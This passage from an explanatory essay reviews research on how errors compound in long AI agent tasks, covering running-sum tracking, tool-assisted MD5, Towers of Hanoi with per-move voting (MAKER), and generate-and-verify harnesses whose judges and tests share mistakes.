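Sinha and colleagues tried some remedies that need no outside verifier. When they asked the model to re-check its total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 often made mistakes in the re-check. A majority vote over several answers, using as many tokens as written reasoning, brought only a marginal gain.

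Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and performance rose as the window shrank. This suits a running sum because the last total contains all the information needed from earlier turns, but an agent fixing a tax bug may need a file it read 30 steps ago.

A verifier could instead leave the error in place and state the correct value. Serval tested this by having Qwen3-8B raise a counter by one at every step. Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, so this doesn't contradict the running-sum result. But when Serval changed one past answer so that the count was ten too high, the model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the true count before every message corrected the error within two steps.

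A single reminder was much less reliable than repeated ones. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before each message, Serval gave the reminder once, just after the model's first counting error. Of 15 runs, five never returned to the true count, and four returned but later went wrong again. With the reminder before every message, none of 20 runs contained a counting error. The reminders came from a program that always had the true count, and a working agent also needs a source like this.

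Removing a mistake from an agent's context can do harm if the mistake has also changed something outside it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had stored a wrong value during a planning task. They then edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 carry on. They measured the share of the next two or three unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct. A note that pointed out the error and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had stored the right value, while leaving the wrong value in storage, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

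These two edits differ in source as well as truth, since the note arrives as a message from the user and the rewritten step appears as the agent's own action. Still, it is fairly clear that a verifier should remove a wrong step from the context only once its effects are undone, and should otherwise leave the error visible with a correction beside it. The running-sum test could not have shown this, because it involves nothing outside the text.

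### Adding exact tools

A calculator would probably help less than expected with the running sum, because models already add almost perfectly when that is their only task. The model would still have to look up the right number and copy its last total into the call. A program that stored both the dictionary and the total would remove far more of the risk, since the model would only have to pass on each new word. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) argues that a model with a calculator may still do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong, but the paper mainly tests models without tools.

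In the closest experiment with exact tools, a model computes MD5, a function that turns a text into a code of 32 characters. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) splits the computation into 196 tool calls, each counted as a step. The tools do all the arithmetic without error. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has to make the calls in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

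With one provider's service, 21 of the 34 runs that returned a code returned the right one. Another 71 runs returned no code, some because the model looped or stopped early and some because they were abandoned development runs. The success rate is 62% without those 71 runs and 20% with them, which corresponds to error rates of about 0.25% and 0.8% per call.

In the failed runs, the tools computed correctly from wrong inputs. Most often the model put the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, which made every later result wrong. Seven runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which suggests that the error could recur on a retry. Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, using a majority vote of three on each calculation. Correcting every mistake in those calculations did not fix a run in which the first model had carried a number wrongly.

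Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context made almost every run collapse, usually within 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the running-sum test, in which models did well without their earlier reasoning. The reason may be that a running sum needs only one number from the past, which is in the last answer, while the MD5 task requires the model to keep track of four numbers, where each goes next, and which round it has reached. Pai and Xian propose letting the model save these numbers with a tool and read them back, but they have not yet tested this.

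## Towers of Hanoi solved by a program and by voting on every move

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg, so each extra disk means solving the smaller puzzle twice, with one move in between. The shortest solution for D disks therefore has 2^D − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. Each move counts as one step, and the steps don't get harder as the solution gets longer, so the puzzle is a convenient test of how errors add up.

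In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models had no tools and had to list every move within a budget of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at about eight (255 moves), and beyond that their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

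The compounding formula predicts much of the collapse. An agent with a 1% error rate per move solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. The success rate therefore appears to drop suddenly as disks are added, even though it follows an ordinary exponential curve as the number of moves grows. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticise the original study for giving no such baseline, and calculate that even a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time.

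A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake at around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect how soon the first mistake comes. In River Crossing, where pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, the same model went wrong after about four moves. The number of moves is a poor measure of the two puzzles' relative difficulty, because Towers of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move and River Crossing requires a search.

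Output limits are another possible explanation, but only for failures on larger puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens hold the solution for at most 12 or 13 disks, and failures beyond that size are not evidence about reasoning. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to cut their answers short, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models wrote out full solutions. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an execution error by Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a seven-disk puzzle that takes 127 moves. The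 model played correctly up to move 22, tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, continued with invalid moves, and declared the puzzle finished at move 63.

### One program in place of thousands of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" and answers under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

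In *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) ran a fuller test with two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. Each model either listed the moves or wrote a Python program, which an interpreter ran. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded for two of the models. Blocks World is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

| Puzzle and model | Method | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 | Size 9 | Size 13 |
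|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | Lists the moves | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | Runs a program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World, DeepSeek-V3 | Lists the moves | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World, DeepSeek-V3 | Runs a program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models solved every Hanoi puzzle up to 13 disks with a program, and none solved nine disks or more without one. When the models wrote the procedure as pseudocode and worked through it themselves, they all still failed at nine disks or more. The gain therefore comes from the interpreter, which executes thousands of moves without error, not from writing the procedure down. This agrees with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that supplying the algorithm made no difference.

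When a program solves the puzzle, the chance of success depends on whether the program is correct rather than on the number of moves, and a mistake in it ruins small puzzles as well as large ones. A program can therefore improve results on long tasks while adding failures on short ones. DeepSeek-V3 did better without a program on the smallest Blocks World puzzles, but on larger ones it succeeded only with a program, and then only one time in five. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, code did not help, and every model failed every time, even on a puzzle that takes 15 moves.

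Five attempts per cell is a small sample, and one of the paper's results can't be correct as reported. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing for 7 to 13 pairs in four attempts out of five. They say they kept the original boat sizes, but Lawsen points out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs with a three-person boat. Either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted invalid answers.

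A model can also use the interpreter to test its program. Khan and colleagues gave two models a solvable River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, which is too large to search exhaustively. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong strategy and returned its invalid output. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a wrong strategy, but it simulated the crossing, detected the failure, and switched to a strategy that worked. With one example per model, this shows only that such a check is possible. Testing a program is worth considerable effort when it replaces thousands of steps.

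*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that, across twelve AI systems and eight kinds of tasks, handing exact work to a tool was far more reliable than longer reasoning. It puts the 50% horizon for unaided state tracking at about 20 steps and extrapolates to a 95% horizon of about 2.4 steps. It recommends using tools to check safety-critical work of this kind at essentially any length.

### One call for each move

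A program is no use if nobody can state a rule for the next step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could make every decision in a very long task itself. They chose the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. They acknowledge that a program could solve it, but they were not interested in the solution itself. Their system, MAKER, uses no tools to choose the moves.

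MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model answers with its move and the resulting position, and the harness copies these into the next prompt.

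No call contains the history of the run, so the context stays short, and earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely in the way Sinha and colleagues observed in the running-sum test. In Meyerson and colleagues' trials on single moves, the error rate changed little as the number of disks grew. However, the model must write out the whole position in every call, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

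MAKER then takes a vote on every move. The harness samples answers until one has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. With k = 3, a move can win by three votes to none, four to one, or five to two. If an answer is too long or in the wrong format, the harness discards it and samples another rather than trying to repair it.

### How a vote lowers the error rate

Suppose each answer is right with chance p, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. For k = 3, one such sequence is right, right, wrong, right, right. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This factor is the same for every pair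 of sequences, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins the vote. As a probability, the chance of a correct step is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1. Voting with k = 3 raises the odds to 99^3, or about 970,000 to 1.

A task of s moves succeeds only if every vote does, which has the chance

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With k = 3, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle right is about 34% at p = 0.99 and about 99.9% at p = 0.999. A small improvement in the model still matters a great deal because voting cubes the odds that each move is correct.

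The same formula shows how large k has to be. To succeed with chance t over s moves, the voted error rate must be at most about (−ln t)/s. Solving for k gives approximately

k ≥ ln(s / (−ln t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required vote lead grows logarithmically with the length of the task, so at p = 0.99, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

This works only if the vote takes place at every move. If each call instead produced 1,000 moves at a per-move accuracy of p = 0.99, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the harness would need several correct answers before it could accept a result. Voting on single moves would take about 3,060 short calls for the same 1,000 moves. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

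### The million-move run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of single moves. Small models without reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, so the team compared the expected cost of solving the whole puzzle. The open model gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest, but they picked gpt-4.1-mini, the cheapest proprietary model, because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one they used to run gpt-oss-20B. For a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, their formula gave k = 3, as it does for any single-answer error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36%.

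The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took at least 3.1 million calls, nearly all of them in the first three rounds of voting. After that, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. However, this was a single run, and one success can't confirm a 95% success rate, since a system with a 50% rate would also succeed half the time. Support for the 95% figure comes mostly from the formula and the measured error rates, and it depends on the errors being independent.

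The errors were not fully independent. If they were, and each answer were wrong one time in a thousand, the first two votes on a move would both be wrong about once in a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues expected one or two such cases in the whole run, but found many more when they included long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the excess. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens, and they set the length limit at 750. In one overlong answer, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves where the strategy allowed for only one, and kept going over the contradiction until it ran out of tokens.

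The format check also caught answers that had lost or duplicated a disk, because it rejected any position in which the 20 disks did not each appear exactly once.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the published wrong answers the model read one list from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk on that peg, when the top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions. Each vote covered both the move and the position, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

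A program that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected placing disk 13 on disk 2. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy", meaning that it relies on repeated samples rather than a rule that determines the answer. Repetition helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting picks that answer 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% of the time with k = 10.

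Even if such steps made up only one in a million, no value of k could raise the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle much above a third, and a large k would make failure on those steps nearly certain. A pilot test of 10,000 random moves would probably miss them, since it would have only about a 1% chance of including any given move. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one bad phrasing does not cause errors in every sample.

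### What voting does to the curve

For a model with p = 0.99, the formulas give these results:

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per move after voting | 99% horizon (moves) | 50% horizon (moves) | Success with 20 disks | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 69 | about 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 98 | 6,794 | about 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 9,750 | 673,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
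| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 965,000 | 67 million | 98.9% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead k by one vote multiplies both horizons by about 99, so the 50% horizon stays about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. For a fixed k, the curve is still exponential and voting changes only its scale. But the 99% horizon grows from one move to thousands, so voting reduces short-task failures when they come from random slips. It doesn't correct a wrong strategy in the prompt, since every vote would follow it.

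If k rises with the length of the task, the chance of success need not fall. At p = 0.99, a 95% chance of success takes k = 4 for 20 disks and k = 7 for 40 disks, although the larger puzzle has about a million times as many moves. For the 64 disks in the puzzle's legend, k = 11 would be enough. The 40-disk puzzle would still take nearly eight trillion calls, mostly because of the number of moves rather than the extra votes on each one. Total cost grows in proportion to s ln s, and running the votes in parallel saves time without reducing that cost.

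Keeping the success rate level in this way changes the shape of the curve across tasks, because each task gets a different amount of checking. Within any one run, the hazard is still constant. An agent that did not know its task's length could raise k as it completed more moves. If k rose fast enough, the hazard would fall so quickly that the chance of ever failing would stay below a fixed limit. This again assumes that no step has a wrong answer more popular than the right one.

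### Where voting on every step can work

The most obvious objection is that Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the plan. They respond that they wanted to test execution separately from insight, and that they used the strategy models suggest most often. This seems fair for Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm and still saw performance collapse, so the plan alone can't explain MAKER's success. But a real agent has to find its own plan, and later votes on individual moves won't catch a mistake in it.

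The experiment also fixed in advance what counts as a step, and a few short lists contained all the information each call needed. Few long tasks are like this. An agent repairing a checkout's tax calculation can't tell at the start how many edits it will make, and the fourth edit may depend on something it noticed in a file much earlier. If the harness leaves that detail out of the prompt, all the voters will lack it, and they may well agree on the same wrong edit.

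Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Under the given strategy, there is only one correct Hanoi move at each step, but two programmers can fix the same bug with different code. If answers must match exactly to count as the same vote, good answers split the vote and may never get ahead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent. This adds another decision that can go wrong at every step, and the judging model can have the same weaknesses as the models that vote.

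These conditions limit MAKER's practical value more than the million error-free moves suggest. If a task has a known plan, a compact state and one correct answer per step, someone can usually write a program for it, and the program will be cheaper and more reliable. Voting is more useful when a step requires judgment about language but still has a short answer, such as sorting many complaints into fixed categories. Even then, voting won't correct the error if the model misreads the same complaint every time.

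Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at a task without a supplied plan, multiplying two five-digit or six-digit numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, and others voted for the best proposal. The system repeated this until the parts were small enough to solve, then combined the results, again by vote. Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and the target of 95% for six-digit numbers. The agents found a workable way to divide the task, which the Hanoi run had not required, but multiplication still has a single exact answer that a calculator can give in one step.

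## Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes a check

When good answers differ too much for a vote to work, a harness can check each answer separately. The model proposes an answer, and if the verifier rejects it, the harness samples another. This method, known as generate-and-verify, works with any check that can recognise a good answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second language model used as a judge.

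Most such checks are sometimes wrong. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A model writes a program that compares only neighbouring numbers. The program passes three of four tests but fails the last, in which the list has a 5 between 1 and 1.2. Without that test, the harness would have kept a wrong program, which is called a false acceptance. A check can also reject a correct answer, for instance when a test expects exact wording that the request didn't specify.

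### The error that survives a check

Let e be the chance that an attempt at a step is wrong, f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt, and τ the chance that it accepts a right one. An attempt is right and passes with chance τ(1 − e), and is wrong and passes with chance fe. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the harness tries again. If every new attempt has the same chances, the rejected ones drop out of the calculation, and the error rate among accepted attempts is

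e' = fe / (fe + τ(1 − e)).

If a model errs on 5% of steps and a verifier accepts 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, then 90.25% of all attempts are right and pass, and 0.5% are wrong and pass. Keeping the first attempt that passes lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.5/90.75, or about 0.55%, and raises the 50% horizon from about 14 steps to about 125. This takes only about 1.1 attempts per step, plus the checks.

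The check multiplies the odds that a step is right by τ/f, here 9.5, raising them from 19:1 to about 180:1. A check therefore helps only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Since the error rate falls by the same factor at every step, all the horizons grow in the same proportion and the curve keeps its shape, though the 99% horizon is still one step.

More retries don't improve on 0.55%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer when the harness makes N attempts and picks at random among those that pass:

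S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a = τ(1 − e) is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s = a + fe is the chance that it passes at all. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, equals 1 − e' and doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling. Stopping at the first accepted attempt gives the same result as picking at random. For the same model and verifier as before, the formula gives:

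| Attempts allowed per step | Chance that the step fails | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 7 |
| 2 | 1.40% | 49 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 110 |
| 4 | 0.56% | 124 |
| No limit | 0.55% | 125 |

When the agent makes only one attempt, the check lowers its success rate, because if the verifier rejects a right answer, the agent has no other answer to submit. Iyengar found this effect with real agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, where filtering single attempts through a model judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

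A better verifier raises the maximum horizon that resampling can reach, mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. If the false acceptance rate f falls from 10% to 1%, the error rate drops to about 0.055% and the 50% horizon rises from 125 steps to about 1,250. Raising the true acceptance rate τ from 0.95 to 1 instead would lengthen the horizon only to 132 steps. False rejections mostly lead to extra attempts, as long as the harness allows enough of them, whereas false acceptances put errors into the result.

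### The ceiling on whole answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit the value of retrying. They sampled many programs per task from models of varying strength on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against much larger test sets to see which were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

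Among programs that passed the check, those from weaker models were wrong more often. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's answers that pass the check, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. This was true of many of the weaker models compared with GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted each wrong accepted program as a loss. When that loss was four times the value of a right program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though attempts were free. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B help explain this. They class 58% of tasks as easy, where the model is right 87% of the time, and the rest as hard, where it is right 13% of the time. Every right program passes the tests, as do a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, about 16% of accepted programs are wrong. But most easy tasks get an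 accepted program on that attempt, so hard tasks make up 83% of those that need a second, and about 42% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are wrong.

Steps within a run also differ in difficulty, so the residual-error formula underestimates errors when it uses an average error rate. Suppose the model is right half the time on one step in ten and always right on the others. Its average error rate is still 5%, but after checking the rate is about 0.95% instead of 0.55%, and the 50% horizon is 72 steps instead of 125. Several rejections in a row are therefore a warning that the next accepted answer may well be wrong. Meir and colleagues use this by moving to another problem after every failed attempt. An agent can't do that when its later steps depend on the current one, but it can stop and ask a person.

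Producing a right answer can be much easier than picking it out. Iyengar used a public collection of 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, was right for only about 43%.

A system can also submit the answer with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by how often the top-scoring answers are right. Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers into one score, reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver reached only about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%. So a scoring method that works well on one kind of problem may do worse than a simple check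 on another.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar tested whether adding judges would catch the errors that a single judge lets through, using published verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate of 51%, that share would have been only about 15%.

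A majority vote strengthens whatever opinion most judges already hold. Let F_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a wrong answer, and T_k the chance that it accepts a right one. Moving from one call to k calls lowers the ceiling if

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, if voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar illustrates this with invented rates. A model is right 40% of the time. Each call accepts 60% of its wrong answers with chance 0.75 and the other 40% with chance 0.05, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers and a large majority vote accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers, voting can't improve on that, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%. But if each call accepts any right answer with chance 0.6, a large vote accepts them all, and the share rises from 46% to 53%.

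On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. That meets the condition for extra calls to do harm, but the final success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls mainly wasted money. On GPQA, the same judges made fewer shared mistakes. Nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and, with 64 sampled answers per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

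A stricter rule would accept an answer only if every check passes it. If checks erred independently, each one would remove the same share of the remaining errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that when some errors are harder to catch than others, those that survive the early checks are the most likely to pass the later ones, so each further check removes a smaller share. In one example, half the answers are right, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the surviving answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks erred independently. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

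Requiring every check to accept an answer can also make the results worse, because right answers have to pass every check too. In a second example, where the checks also reject a third of right answers on average, the share of surviving answers that are right peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty. e' depends on τ, and requiring more acceptances lowers τ. If τ falls faster than f, the accepted answers get worse, however many times the harness retries. Han's suggestion that false rejections only lead to extra attempts when the harness can retry therefore seems wrong.

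### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The false acceptance rate depends on the model that makes the errors as well as on the verifier. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

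Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, as judges. GPT-4o's advantage shrank when the answers came from strong models or the problems were very hard. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that gets its own solution wrong may reject a right answer. In the second-hardest quarter of problems, 39% of false rejections involved such a mistake. These models are now old, but a later judge could make the same mistake on problems that are hard for it.

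Tests written in advance show the same pattern. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which falls as models improve. Both findings can be true. For example, if a weaker model is right 10% of the time, a stronger one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program plus 1.5% of the weaker model's wrong programs and 31% of the stronger model's, then about 12% of the weaker model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the stronger model's.

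The stronger model still does better in that example, but by less than you would expect from its accuracy. At small error rates, e' is roughly proportional to f times e. If a new model halves the error rate per step but its errors are twice as likely to pass the check, the agent's horizon hardly changes.

Iyengar compared how often 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, passed wrong answers from two generators. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar set the passing score separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would give. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. This suggests that recalibrating a scored verifier after each change of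 generator can remove this difference, although the comparison covers only two generators on one set of problems. A fixed test suite has no passing score to adjust, so it needs better tests.

### From whole answers to single steps

All these experiments concern whole answers, such as a solution to a maths problem, a short program or a complete patch for a software issue. The residual-error formula applies to a single step of a longer run only if further conditions hold.

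The harness must be able to return to the state before the rejected step, which is possible after a file edit but not after sending an email. The verifier must also be able to judge each step before later steps are done. In the checkout repair, the tests may fail after a correct second edit because the third file still uses the old tax function. Each new attempt must also have the same chance of success as the one before. A rejected attempt left in the context may lead the model to repeat the mistake, as errors did in the running-sum test, while an explanation from the verifier may make the next attempt better. f and τ must be measured on the agent's own steps, because rates for complete programs are a poor guide to rates for single edits.

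If these conditions hold, checking each step works much better than checking only the end. Take a 40-step task where, as before, each step has a 5% chance of error and the check accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. With a check at every step, the run succeeds about 80% of the time and takes about 44 step attempts. If the harness instead checks only the finished result and restarts the whole task after a rejection, just 13% of runs are correct before the check. About 58% of accepted results are correct, and reaching one accepted result takes roughly 190 steps. A check at the end is often more accurate, since the finished program can be run. To match the 80%, it would have to accept only about 3.5% of wrong results, and the harness would then need more than six full runs on average.

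### Errors that no retry removes

Suppose the checkout agent misunderstands which country's tax applies to a gift order. It makes the same mistake on every attempt, and a judge that misreads the rule in the same way accepts it every time. If 0.2% of an agent's steps are like this, its average success rate per step can't exceed 99.8%. If those steps are scattered at random, the 50% horizon can't exceed ln 0.5 / ln 0.998, or about 346 steps. The table shows how this 0.2% error floor affects the gains from improving the verifier, with a model error rate of 5% and τ = 0.95 on the remaining steps.

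| False acceptance rate on the remaining steps | 50% horizon without the floor | 50% horizon with it | 99% horizon without the floor | 99% horizon with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 92 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,251 | 271 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 12,511 | 337 | 181 | 4 |
| 0 | no limit | 346 | no limit | 5 |

The first tenfold improvement in the verifier roughly triples the 50% horizon, and the next lengthens it by only about a quarter. Nearly all the remaining failures come from errors that the verifier never catches, but a team that sees the smaller second gain might wrongly conclude that checking has stopped working.

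Shared mistakes also affect short tasks, because they are as likely at the third step as at the three-hundredth. If they occur at 0.2% of steps, a ten-step task fails 2% of the time even if the verifier catches every other error, and the 99% horizon is five steps. Repeating the whole task doesn't help if the cause is part of the task, such as an ambiguous sentence in the tax rules. In that case, half of all 346-step tasks would always succeed and the rest would always fail. When METR repeated tasks, each one mostly succeeded every time or failed every time, although ordinary differences in difficulty could also explain that.

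The average rate of shared errors is not enough to predict success on very long tasks, because success also depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. Suppose they occur on 2% of steps in one task out of ten and never in the others, so that the average is still 0.2%. If the verifier catches all other errors, the 99% horizon is still five steps, but the success rate never falls below 90% at any length, so the limit of 346 steps no longer applies.

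Even the average is hard to measure. At 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 steps already checked for correctness would contain about two such errors. Han proposes asking the verifier for repeated verdicts on the model's own wrong answers. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate how strongly the verdicts agree. But in simulations with 4,000 wrong answers, five verdicts per answer could barely separate errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, while fifty could separate them.

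To remove such errors, Han recommends changing the verifier's model family or its source of evidence rather than adding more checks of the same kind. But a model from another family may still fail on many of the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, across the MATH problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but judges often work by solving the problem too. For the gift orders, a comparison with invoices that an accountant has already approved would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the rule.

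## How agents recover from mistakes in 2,518 recorded runs

An agent that makes a mistake often gets a chance to fix it. If the checkout agent forgets one of the files that call the tax function, the next test run will probably fail and show which file it missed. To find out how often agents use these chances, researchers have to read complete records of runs and mark the wrong steps.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues examined 2,518 recorded runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Of these, 1,851 come from Terminal-Bench, where an agent types commands in a Linux terminal; 565 from the SWE-bench family of software issues; and 102 from BixBench, which asks for analyses of biological data. The paper calls the terminal tasks "computer use", though the agents never operate a graphical screen. The software and terminal runs average about 30 steps, and the longest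 has 200. For these runs, the team drew on existing collections, including the one in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The agents used five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may recover more often.

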